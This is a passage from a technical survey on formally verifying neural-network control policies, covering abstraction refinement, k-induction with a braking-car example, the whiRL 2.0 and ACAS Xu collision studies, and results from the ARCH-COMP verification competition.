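| 8-puzzle, aware of cost (16) | 4 | 30 | 15 | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| 8 blocks, aware of cost (16) | 2 | 13 | 8 | 169 s | 8 s |
| Transport (16) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 s | 246 s |
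| Transport (32) | 1 | 22 | 20 | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport (64) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 s | 16 s |

nuXmv has no special support for neural networks, so the comparison says little about how the loop would fare against another tool built for them. Two of the nuXmv methods also use predicates with automatic refinement. One of them solved a single instance and the other none, which suggests that the solver for single decisions matters as much as the loop around it. Jain and colleagues found a more even contest for policies made of decision trees, where the two approaches often succeeded on different problems.

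The tool needed between 3 and 72 rounds for the policies it decided. In the 14 proofs, the policy caused about a quarter of the rounds (81 of 329), and most rounds went into learning how the environment behaves. In the six unsafe cases, the policy caused two thirds (66 of 98). The most extreme case was the Transport policy with 32 neurons per layer, which caused 20 of its 22 rounds. Vinzent and colleagues presume that the loop was searching for the right start state, one failed run at a time. The violation is one step long, so an exact test would have needed just one copy of the network. Using the exact test on short paths might save many rounds.

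Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, but decided three fewer overall. The largest gain came from searching the abstract model in a better order. Except in the last round of a proof, the tool can stop a round as soon as it finds one path to a bad group. It therefore starts with the groups that look closest to a bad state, measured by how many predicates have different values from those a bad state must have. For the car, a collision means x ≤ 0, which implies both x − v ≤ 0 and x − 2v ≤ 0. A group where only x − 2v ≤ 0 holds is two predicates away from a collision, and a group where x − v ≤ 0 also holds is one away. This search order allowed the tool to decide seven more policies. It cut the time for one unsafe Blocksworld policy from about 8 hours to under 3 minutes, but made no real difference in Transport.

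Two of the 14 proofs depended on policies getting stuck. These policies may choose an action whose guard is false, which ends the run, and a run that ends early cannot reach a bad state. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, repeated the tests with a common remedy, a filter that lets the policy choose only among possible actions. With the filter, both 8-puzzle policies from the 14 are unsafe. Of the 12 Blocksworld policies, eight are still safe, and the other four exceeded the time or memory limit. The original proofs were correct for the unfiltered policies, but anyone who deploys a policy with such a filter needs to verify it with the filter.

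### Choosing predicates that matter to the policy

Witness splitting adds a limit for every variable on which the two states differ, including variables that have no effect on the decision. If the car's failing state and witness had also differed in speed, witness splitting would have added a limit on speed, which is not an input to the network. In 2023, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* by borrowing a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers.

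The method starts at the witness and moves some of its variables towards their values in the failing state, by up to a fraction ε of the distance. If no such change alters the policy's choice, those variables are irrelevant at that ε. The method goes through the variables one at a time, beginning with those that affect the network's outputs least, and uses Marabou to check whether each can join the irrelevant set. The remaining variables are relevant. If ε is very small, every variable is irrelevant, so a binary search finds the smallest ε, to within 0.05, at which at least one variable is relevant. The method then adds predicates only for the relevant variables.

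Vinzent and colleagues also varied where to split each variable. Besides the witness's value, they tried the midpoint between the two states and the point given by ε. The midpoint can save a round of refinement. For example, if the car's failing state is at 6 metres and the witness is at 8, splitting at the midpoint separates 6 from 7 immediately.

The experiments covered seven versions on 18 policies, with ten random seeds each. As intended, selecting relevant variables reduced the number of predicates added in policy-caused rounds. For one six-block policy, the average fell from 26 to 10. But the total number of predicates hardly changed, because the environment-caused rounds added more, and the loop needed more rounds overall (31 instead of 21 for the same policy).

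The results on running time were inconclusive. Versions that selected relevant variables were fastest on 7 of the 16 policies that any version solved, and versions that used all variables were fastest on 5. On 9 of the 16, even a version that picked variables and split points at random had a running time of the same order of magnitude as the fastest. Times also varied from seed to seed, often by as much as the average. Splitting at the witness usually beat splitting at the midpoint, despite the car example. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks are too small to show the benefit of a better choice.

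### When outcomes have probabilities

The 2023 algorithm reports a violation however unlikely it is. The 2026 extension by Vinzent and colleagues instead checks whether the probability of reaching a bad state can exceed a given limit. Where the environment model allows several outcomes without assigning them probabilities, the analysis assumes the worst case.

A single path is no longer enough for a counterexample, because the probability of a violation may be spread over many paths. The algorithm therefore collects abstract paths, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the limit. Such a set can be spurious for the same reasons as a single path. One of its paths may be impossible in the environment, or the policy may not choose the actions on it.

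It can also fail when every path is possible on its own. Suppose the limit on collision risk is 10 per cent and two abstract paths lead to a collision, each with a probability of 6 per cent, so that together they exceed the limit. If one can happen only when the car starts at nine metres and the other only when it starts at ten, no single start state has a risk above 6 per cent. This mismatch may come from the environment alone or appear only under the policy, so there are four possible causes in total. Adding predicates that separate these start states fixes the problem.

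Checking the policy's part exactly would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm tests only one subset of the paths, the one with the highest total probability that the environment permits from a single start state. It may therefore miss a real counterexample in a given round. As in the 2023 algorithm, further refinement compensates for this, and the proof that the loop terminates relies on the number of states being finite.

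The tool can also bound the worst-case probability from above and below by adjusting the limit as it runs. Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of task, network and filter setting, after changing the tasks so that chance affected safety. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks could now drop onto the table. The tool reached its target of bounds at most 0.05 apart in 16 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The worst-case probability of a violation was at least 0.95 in ten of these cases and between 0.17 and 0.41 in the other six. The fastest run among those six took 18 seconds, for a four-block policy, and gave bounds of 0.37 and 0.41.

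Of the 16 unfinished cases, five ended with bounds less than 0.3 apart, but for ten, including all four Transport cases, the tool established only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1. Analysing counterexamples was often the bottleneck, taking more than half the time in six of the 32 cases. In eight cases, the tool had to collect over 10,000 paths. Even so, five established probabilistic model checkers, none designed for neural networks, completed only one of the 32 cases between them, in 180 seconds compared with under 80 for the new tool.

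## Counterexamples that start in unreachable states

An UNSAT answer to a k-step query does not cover runs longer than k steps. The k-induction method can extend the answer to runs of any length, using queries of the same kind. It also produces a new kind of misleading counterexample, in which every transition is real but the run starts in a state the system never reaches.

### Induction over k steps

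Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, set out the method for digital circuits. It needs two UNSAT answers:

1. *Base case.* Can a run from a start state reach a bad state within its first k states? This is the ordinary k-step query.
2. *Inductive step.* Can k good states in a row, beginning anywhere, lead to a bad one?

With B(s) for "s is bad", the second query is

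¬B(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ) ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ B(sₖ₊₁)

If both queries are UNSAT, no run of any length reaches a bad state. If some run did, its first bad state would come after at least k good states, because the base case rules out bad states in the first k positions. The last k of these good states, followed by the bad state, would then satisfy the second query, which contradicts its UNSAT answer.

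The second query omits the start condition I, so a SAT answer does not prove a violation. The counterexample may start in a state that no real run reaches. When k = 1, such a state is usually called a counterexample to induction, as in *CIll* (2026), a method that uses language models to propose invariants.

### A real crash from an impossible start

Let T be the car's exact equations, so the model contains no false transitions. With k = 1, the solver can return the state x = 1, v = 4. This state is good because the car has not yet hit the wall, but one second later the car is at x = −3.

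Replaying the counterexample in a simulator reproduces this crash. When the simulator starts at a distance of one metre and speed 4, the network brakes with strength 8, but braking affects only the next second's movement, so the car still covers four metres. The simulated run matches the counterexample on every value, so there is no transition constraint to repair.

The user has to determine whether any run from a permitted start state reaches (1, 4). Checking the start condition is not enough either, because the car can reach states that do not satisfy it. Neither (1, 4) nor (2, 1) is a permitted start state, yet the car reaches (2, 1).

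For the car, looking one step back is enough to show that (1, 4) is unreachable. Solving the equations for a state that leads to (1, 4) gives only (7, 6). At seven metres, the network brakes with strength 2, which reduces the speed from 6 to 4. But the car starts at speed 4 and never speeds up, so it cannot reach (7, 6).

To check whether a state such as (1, 4) is reachable, the user can run the k-step query with "the state is (1, 4)" in place of the bad condition. If the answer is SAT, the returned run, continued from (1, 4) to the crash, is a real violation. If the answer is UNSAT, it shows only that the state can't be reached within k states. To rule the state out completely, the user needs an invariant that it does not satisfy.

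Excluding states one at a time would take too long, just as forbidding single transitions would. For each state that leads to a violation, the algorithm in *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) looks for a condition that excludes that state along with many others, and that no run can break within a certain number of steps. It keeps strengthening these conditions until they form an invariant or it finds a real violation.

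### An invariant for the car

The quantity x − v is the car's position one second from now, so a natural candidate is x − v ≥ 1. On its own it fails. A car at ten metres and speed 9 satisfies it, coasts to one metre, and is then at (1, 9), where x − v is −8. Adding a speed limit repairs the candidate:

x − v ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 4

At the start, x is at least 9 and v is 4, so x − v is at least 5 and both parts hold. Now suppose they hold at some moment. The next speed is max(0, v − a), which lies between 0 and v and so stays within the limit. For the first part there are three cases:

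- *The car is at nine metres or more.* It coasts, so v′ = v and x′ − v′ = x − 2v, which is at least 9 − 8 = 1.
- *The car is below nine metres and still moving after it brakes.* Then v′ = v − (9 − x), and x′ − v′ = (x − v) − (v − 9 + x) = 9 − 2v, which is again at least 1.
- *The car is below nine metres and braking stops it.* Then v′ = 0, and x′ − v′ = x − v, which is at least 1 by assumption.

Every step therefore preserves the condition. Since x ≥ 1 + v and v is never negative, the car always stays at least one metre from the wall. This bound is exact because the real car stops one metre from the wall.

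A solver can check the same argument. With J(s) for the invariant, it has to return UNSAT for three queries:

I(s) ∧ ¬J(s)

J(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ∧ ¬J(s′)

J(s) ∧ B(s)

Only the second contains the network, and it needs just one copy of it. The proof also works for the earlier refined model, in which the next speed can be anything from 0 to max(0, v − a), because a lower next speed only increases x′ − v′.

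An invariant is a refinement, but it does not meet the proof obligation for a new transition constraint, because it excludes the physically possible move from (1, 4) to a crash. Excluding that move is sound because no run from a permitted start state makes it. The first two queries show this, so they replace the old obligation. *Beyond k-induction* (2019) similarly describes the inductive step as over-approximating the reachable states, and invariants as bringing the approximation closer to them.

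Skipping that proof can lead a verifier to call unsafe programs safe. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015), in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, examined a shortcut in the program verifier ESBMC, which carried the starting values of some variables into the inductive step without checking that they still applied. They reimplemented the shortcut in their own tool and ran it on 2,814 programs. It produced 263 wrong proofs of safety, compared with one when the tool used only invariants it had proved.

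### Raising k or adding an invariant

A larger k sometimes rules out an unreachable starting state without an invariant. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives an example in which three variables x, y and z start as 0, 1 and 2 and rotate their values at each step, and the property to prove is that x never equals y. Assuming the property in one state doesn't prove it for the next, because y might equal z, and the rotation would then move those equal values into x and y. If the property holds in three consecutive states, all three values must differ, so it also holds in the next state.

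The car example shows where a larger k helps and where it fails. The table lists the result of the inductive step under the exact equations, with a start state for each SAT result.

| Assumed in every state | k = 1 | k = 2 | Any larger k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | SAT, from (1, 4) | SAT, from (18, 9) | SAT, from (9k, 9) |
| 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 | SAT, from (1, 4) | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| x − v ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |

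In the first row, a car 9k metres away at speed 9 coasts through k good states and then hits the wall. The solver can find such a counterexample for any k by starting the car further back. The speed limit, which is an invariant by itself, rules these counterexamples out. Whether the car coasts or brakes, it can crash after two good states only if its speed v in the first one satisfies 2v ≥ 9, so no collision is possible below a speed of 4.5.

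Beyer and colleagues describe the same problem in a short program where a counter s cycles from 1 to 4 and two totals must be equal whenever s is 1. For every k, the solver can start in the unreachable state s = −k with unequal totals, so the property is violated only after k steps that satisfy it. Adding the simple invariant s ≥ 1 lets the proof succeed at k = 4, and a stronger invariant lets it succeed at k = 2. Across 2,814 programs, they obtained 1,036 correct results without invariants and 1,981 with invariants that a second analysis kept strengthening during the proof attempts. Total computing time fell from 400 to 170 hours, mainly because fewer attempts kept raising k until they ran out of time.

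For finite systems, Sheeran and colleagues close the gap by requiring all states in a run to be different. Some k is then always large enough, because a finite system eventually runs out of new states. But the number of extra constraints grows with the square of k, and Sheeran and colleagues warn that the k required may be far too large. The requirement would not help in the car's case, since the runs in the first row never repeat a position.

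An invariant avoids the extra copies of the network that a larger k requires, but someone has to find it, and no algorithm can do so in every case. A condition may also hold in every reachable state and still fail the second query. For the car, x ≥ 1 always holds, but (1, 4) satisfies it and the next state does not. Such a condition has to be combined with another, as x − v ≥ 1 was with the speed limit. If the counterexample starts in a reachable state, no invariant can exclude it.

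### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Guy Amir, Michael Schapira and Guy Katz brought k-induction to neural policies in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between the two queries. The property is false if the bounded query returns SAT and true if the induction query returns UNSAT. If neither happens, the tool raises k by one and tries again until it runs out of time.

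For liveness properties, with G(s) for "s is good", the induction query is

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

If the answer is UNSAT, every k consecutive states include a good one, so good states recur forever. Unlike the search for a loop, this check covers runs that never repeat a state. A SAT answer is inconclusive even when the first state is reachable, because a good state may come right after the k states.

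Amir, Schapira and Katz report these proofs for the three systems that Eliyahu and colleagues had studied:

| System | Property | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | k-induction, k = 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lowers its rate under heavy packet loss | k-induction, k = 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Does not favour the highest resolution when downloads are slow | k-induction, k = 1 | About 20 minutes |
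| DeepRM | Prefers starting the second job to waiting, if all queued jobs are identical | One decision, with resource use left free | A few seconds |

Neither Aurora result is safe to rely on. The first conflicts with the earlier work by Eliyahu and colleagues, who found a two-state loop in which Aurora never raises its rate. That loop would satisfy the induction query at k = 2, so the two results cannot both be right for the same network, model and property. The proof may concern a different property, that Aurora does not stay at exactly the same rate, for which the earlier tool had found no violation. However, the formal definition in the paper's appendix requires an increase. The second result is in doubt because *Reinfier and Reintrainer* reports a violation of the same property, and the encoding error that the whiRL team confirmed changed the answer for that property.

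The Pensieve proof is narrower than its description. Amir, Schapira and Katz describe the property as lowering the resolution in poor conditions, but the formula requires only that the highest resolution score lower than some other resolution. They fixed the playback buffer at 4 seconds and the last bitrate at the second-lowest, and tried download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so the proof does not cover a download time of 4.05 seconds or a decision that follows a chunk at the lowest resolution.

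For DeepRM, the tool used no induction. It let the cluster's resource use take any value, which over-approximates the real system, and proved that the policy ranks starting the second job above waiting at every level of use. The policy therefore tries to start a job even when the cluster is full. It was unclear whether the system could reach the full-cluster states in the earlier DeepRM counterexamples. The proof removes most of that doubt, because a full cluster with five identical jobs waiting is enough to cause the error, and that state is not unusual.

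### Searching for invariants by halving

whiRL 2.0 also has a semi-automated search for invariants. The user chooses a property of the output and marks the inputs or outputs whose bounds may change. The tool then repeatedly halves a range, running one query each time, until it finds the point where the answer switches between SAT and UNSAT.

For the car, such a search could look for the highest speed limit at which the inductive step is UNSAT with k = 2. Starting from limits of 0 and 9, it would converge to 4.5. A limit under 4 is not an invariant because it excludes the car's start state, so the useful limits run from 4 up to, but not including, 4.5.

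Amir, Schapira and Katz used the search to bound how far Aurora can lower its rate in excellent conditions, and to look for loss levels at which it always lowers its rate. Each search took seconds. They then ran the second search on several Auroras that they had trained on the same data. These had earned similar rewards but failed to slow down under different conditions. Some failed only when the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while others failed once the ratios passed a fixed value.

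These results concern single decisions, and the queries behind them contain no transitions. The queries exclude no states, so they could not rule out an unreachable start state. In Aurora's model, no start state needs to be ruled out, because the model allows any state within the input bounds as a start.

### A spacecraft that has to dock

In a later study, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) relied on raising k alone. They verified a policy that steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. They wanted to show that, from any state, either the distance to the target or the speed is lower by a minimum amount after some number of steps k. Speed cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer.

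Mandal and colleagues' first network had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples at every k they tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from its target and moved steadily away for many steps before turning round. They responded by changing the policy, cutting the layers to 20 neurons each and altering the training reward to favour direct approaches. The property then held in all 71 regions they had divided the state space into, at values of k from 1 to 12. Verification took under two seconds for half the regions and about 72 minutes for the slowest.

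The proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the target and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, both measured along each axis. The argument applies the property repeatedly, so it holds only if the spacecraft also stays within those bounds, and proving that would require a separate invariant. Mandal and colleagues also leave the proof that a spacecraft keeps getting closer once it has begun to approach for future work.

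*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that counterexamples to induction on the same task clustered in a cone-shaped region, where the spacecraft is close to the target along one axis and has to make elaborate manoeuvres to dock. If a spacecraft can enter that region, these counterexamples start in reachable states and no invariant will remove them. The difficulty is then that the property takes more steps to come true than the solver can handle.

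## Refining models of continuous motion

The predicate loop may never finish when positions and speeds are real numbers. If the motion is also nonlinear, the verifier usually has to estimate the range of states that even a single step can reach. It can improve the estimate by splitting a region of states into smaller ones, rounding states to a finer grid, or tightening its bounds on the equations.

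### How errors grow and what splitting costs

Suppose the car coasts, and air resistance takes 0.1v² off its speed each second:

v′ = v − 0.1v²

The car's speed is between 3 and 5, and air resistance reduces it by between 0.9 and 2.5 in the next step. The simplest verifier bounds these two terms separately, so it computes that the next speed lies between 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. The true range is only 2.1 to 2.5. The estimate is loose because it allows a car at speed 3 to have the air resistance of a car at speed 5.

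The next step starts from the loose range and makes it looser. After two seconds the estimate runs from about −1.2 to 4.1, so it includes a car that air resistance has pushed backwards. Splitting the starting range into equal pieces, and following each piece separately, reduces the error:

| Pieces | Speed after 1 second | Speed after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 4.1 | −1.18 to 4.08 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 3.4 | 0.34 to 3.18 |
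| 4 | 1.78 to 2.98 | 1.10 to 2.58 |
| 8 | 1.94 to 2.74 | 1.39 to 2.24 |
| True range | 2.1 to 2.5 | 1.66 to 1.88 |

With one variable, the excess width after one second is 3.2 divided by the number of pieces, so halving the error doubles the work. Cutting each of four variables into eight pieces gives 4,096 regions, and doing the same for six variables gives 262,144.

A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. The same equation can be written as

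v′ = 2.5 − 0.1(5 − v)²

Now v occurs only once, so the verifier cannot give it two values at once. The estimate is exact after both seconds, with a single piece.

When splitting is unavoidable, choosing carefully where to split and reusing earlier results both help. The algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues can split a state variable at any time step, not only at the start, which tightens every bound that depends on that variable. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) avoids ruling out the same combination of conditions twice. A combination that the solver has ruled out for a whole region is also impossible in its parts, because each smaller query only adds restrictions to the one it came from.

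### Rounding what the network sees

A grid can also change the system itself, as in a study of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks are a common test for verifiers. Its designers computed a large table of advisories, then compressed it about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which network runs. Every second, that network outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

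Most work on these networks checks single decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They define a collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. The aircraft the system controls flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flies at up to 1,200.

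The conditions are easy for the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions would be much harder, but a system that fails under these cannot be safe in general.

Under a fixed turn command, one second of flight is a linear function of the aircraft's positions and velocity components, so Bak and Tran could calculate the motion exactly. They approximated the network's input instead. Their first grid divided relative positions into 500-foot squares, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. The network receives one representative state for each cell, so every state in the cell gets the same advisory. This method, called state quantization, turns the policy into a finite table that can be filled in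 by running the network, without a solver, whatever the network's size or design.

The rounded system is not an over-approximation. When the policy acts differently in states that are grouped together, predicate abstraction keeps all of the actions, but rounding keeps only one. If the braking car's position is rounded to the middle of each metre, a car at 6.9 metres brakes as if it were at 6.5, with strength 2.5 instead of 2.1. The real car brakes less, so it might crash where the rounded one does not. Bak and Tran point out that a proof about the rounded system therefore does not cover the original. The proof would cover an aircraft that ran the rounding step on board, and they suggest that doing so could make certification easier.

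### Searching backwards from collisions

There are far fewer ways to collide than ways to begin an encounter, so Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work back:

1. Divide all collision states into small sets. Only relative position matters, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east.
2. For one set and one final advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier.
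3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier states, and keep the cells where it really gives that advisory. Since the previous advisory determines which network runs, do this for all five possibilities.
4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, the rounded system cannot reach that set of collisions. If a cell lies entirely outside the system's range, it is a valid start, and the rounded system is unsafe.

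The first grid produced 4 squares, 11 speed ranges for the controlled aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which combine into 1,267,200 sets. Halving the position and speed steps multiplies that number by 16.

When the search finds an unsafe start, Bak and Tran take a point from the middle of the region and replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, the counterexample came from the rounding, so they halve the grid steps one after another and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a real collision or a safe rounded system. But the proof relies on an impractical step for systems where no small region of starts fails in the same way, which is halving the grid down to the precision of the computer's numbers.

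### The collisions were real

The full range of speeds needed no refinement. The coarse grid usually gave a counterexample in under a minute, and the original system also collided when Bak and Tran ran it from the same starting points.

In one case, the controlled aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. A longer range might solve that problem. Another case is more worrying, because the system causes the collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind on a path that the slower aircraft has already left. Given the starting values in the published trace, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. The system orders a series of right turns that bring the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart.

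Because slow aircraft were having trouble, Bak and Tran next limited the controlled aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With position steps of 250 feet and speed steps of 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof used 3.7 million sets and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Besides the rounding, the proof has another gap. It checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

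For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, so the grid was refined until a replay on the original networks also ended in a collision. In that replay, the controlled aircraft flew at 964 feet per second and the intruder at 1,198. The case counts as a collision because the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when the vertical separation runs out, just inside the 500-foot limit. A tiny change in the flight could remove the violation.

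Random simulation would probably have missed it. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same height and another 150 million in which their vertical separation was running out. The first group produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs, and the second produced 0.07. In the second group, no collision involved a controlled aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

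The backward search also found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, while the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928. Late in that run, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right as the measured angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

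Their backward search took 61 seconds at one fixed pair of speeds, while an earlier proof for a similar but simpler system took 227 processor hours at the same speeds. But the earlier proof applies to the real networks, because its method over-approximated them, whereas the faster proof applies only to the rounded system.

Backward search can avoid rounding. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines backward search with forward analysis and reports better performance. *BernBRS* (2026) merges several steps of a policy and its environment into a single network without error, provided that each step of the environment is linear apart from a constant. If that environment is a simplified model of nonlinear motion, the guarantee covers only the simplified model.

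### Filtering whole regions of counterexamples

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer avoid following the motion step by step. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, they start with a control envelope, a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state, that someone has already proved safe for the continuous motion over unlimited time. The proof comes with an invariant. It then remains to check that the network obeys the rules wherever the invariant holds. With J(s) for the invariant, C(s, a) for "action a is allowed in s" and π for the policy, the query is

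J(s) ∧ ¬C(s, π(s))

UNSAT means that the policy is safe for ever, and the query needs only one copy of the network. The difficulty is that J and C are usually nonlinear. Mosaic, the method that Teuber and colleagues built for such queries, works in four stages:

1. Enclose each nonlinear condition between straight pieces, using the OVERT method of Sidrane and colleagues.
2. Divide the input space so that each part gives a query with only linear conditions and a simple logical form.
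3. Have a linear verifier list every region of counterexamples in which no ReLU changes sign. Within such a region the network is a linear formula.
4. Check each region against the original nonlinear conditions with a general solver, and discard it if no point in it is a true counterexample.

The last stage is fast because its queries no longer contain the network's neurons. Suppose the braking car's envelope requires a braking strength of at least v²/4 at speed v, for speeds up to 4. A linear verifier can replace v²/4 with the upper bound v. It would then report a violation at position 7.5 metres and speed 2, where the network brakes with strength 1.5. Across the region with positions x from 7 to 8 and speeds from 1 to 2, the network's output is 9 − x, which is at least 1, while v²/4 is at most 1. One small query therefore rules out every false counterexample in the region.

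Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a system that advises pilots when to climb or descend. The system uses a different 270-neuron network after each advisory, and they checked eight of these networks against intruders in level flight. Two were safe, but the proof for the one used after "do not climb" succeeded only because the filter removed spurious counterexamples that the straight-line bounds had created. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. Listing all the regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, though the first was found in between two minutes and an hour and a half. In one example, a pilot who has been told to climb is told to descend instead, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

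A complete list is useful for retraining or for deciding where a backup controller should take over. However, the filter confirms only that the network makes a forbidden decision in the listed states, and the aircraft may never reach some of them.

### Learning a simpler model with a proven error

Another option is to replace the equations of motion with something easier to analyse. In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train a small ReLU network N to approximate the function f that gives a system's rate of change. The network represents the environment, and the systems they study have no neural policy.

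A learner fits N to sample points. A certifier, which is a solver for nonlinear formulas, then searches the whole region of interest for a state x where

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε

for a chosen error limit ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that point and others near it to the samples and trains again. If none exists, the verifier uses the model

rate of change = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where the disturbance d may take any permitted value at any moment. The true rate of change never differs from N(x) by more than ε, so some choice of d always reproduces it. The model therefore contains every real trajectory, and the certifier's UNSAT answer meets the proof obligation for it.

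For the coasting car, N has to imitate the air resistance 0.1v² at speeds from 0 to 4. The best single straight line is 0.4v − 0.2, which is wrong by up to 0.2. If the limit is 0.1, the certifier can return v = 2, where the line gives 0.6 and the true value is 0.4. Adding one neuron lets the line bend there:

N(v) = 0.2v − 0.05 + 0.4 ReLU(v − 2)

The largest error is now 0.05, and the certifier accepts it. The extra precision makes verification harder, because each bend divides the state space into more regions with their own linear motion, and the verifier has to track the system from one region to the next.

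Abate and colleagues compared this approach with Flow*, an established tool that approximates motion with high-order polynomials. On two ordinary problems Flow* was much faster, taking 1 and 62 seconds, while the neural abstractions took more than 200 seconds each. On a third, Flow*'s error grew out of control before the end of the run, while the neural abstraction succeeded in about five minutes. Neural abstractions also handled three systems that Flow* could not analyse because their equations contain terms that become infinitely steep, as a square root does at zero. The learned networks had at most 28 neurons and divided the state space into at most 32 regions. The problems had few variables, and certification took most of the time, so larger systems remain difficult.

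### When the policy chooses at random

Some policies give each action a probability instead of choosing one. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker bound each action's probability within a region and split the region until the gap between the bounds is small enough. They choose each cut by sampling 1,000 states and finding the line that best separates those where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely. The shape of the regions can matter as much as their size. In one task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Bacci and Parker first saved time by reusing an earlier region whenever it contained a new one. With rectangular regions, the analysis took 30 minutes and showed only that the chance of failure was at most 63 per cent. With octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of variables, it took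 three minutes longer and proved that the chance was zero, so the whole 63 per cent had come from the approximation. Without reusing regions, rectangles lowered the upper bound to 0.6 per cent, but the analysis took 91 minutes. In a cruise-control task, octagons with a maximum gap of 0.5 between the bounds on an action's probability showed in 30 minutes that the risk of a crash was at most 12 per cent. Reducing the gap to 0.33 lowered that figure to 7.8 per cent but doubled the time.

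### What verification tools can decide

An annual competition compares tools that analyse neural controllers together with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of five tools on 12 problems. The table covers some of these problems and the four tools that analysed the same version of them. "Boxes" are the pieces into which a tool split the start region, and the table includes their number where the report gives it.

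| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 12 boxes, 11 s | Verified, 1,400 boxes, 99 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | Verified, 225 boxes, 67 s | Verified, 72 boxes, 40 min | Undecided |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 30 s | Verified, 1,024 boxes, 58 min | Undecided | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Verified, 7 min | Verified, 640 boxes, 2 min | Undecided | Undecided |
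| Airplane | Falsified, 3 s | Falsified, 6 s | Falsified, 5 s | Falsified, 36 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided | Undecided |

Tight bounds often save more time than splitting sets of states into smaller boxes. CORA, which represents these sets by curved shapes, verified the quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach needed over a thousand boxes and almost an hour. But no tool is best on every problem, since CORA could not decide the double pendulum.

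Changing the policy can help too. For the navigation problem, the organisers supplied a second controller, trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2 seconds, compared with 7 minutes for the standard controller. JuliaReach and NNV had both failed on the standard controller but verified the second one.

Falsifying a property is usually quick because one run that violates it is enough. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds so that rounding errors cannot produce a false alarm.

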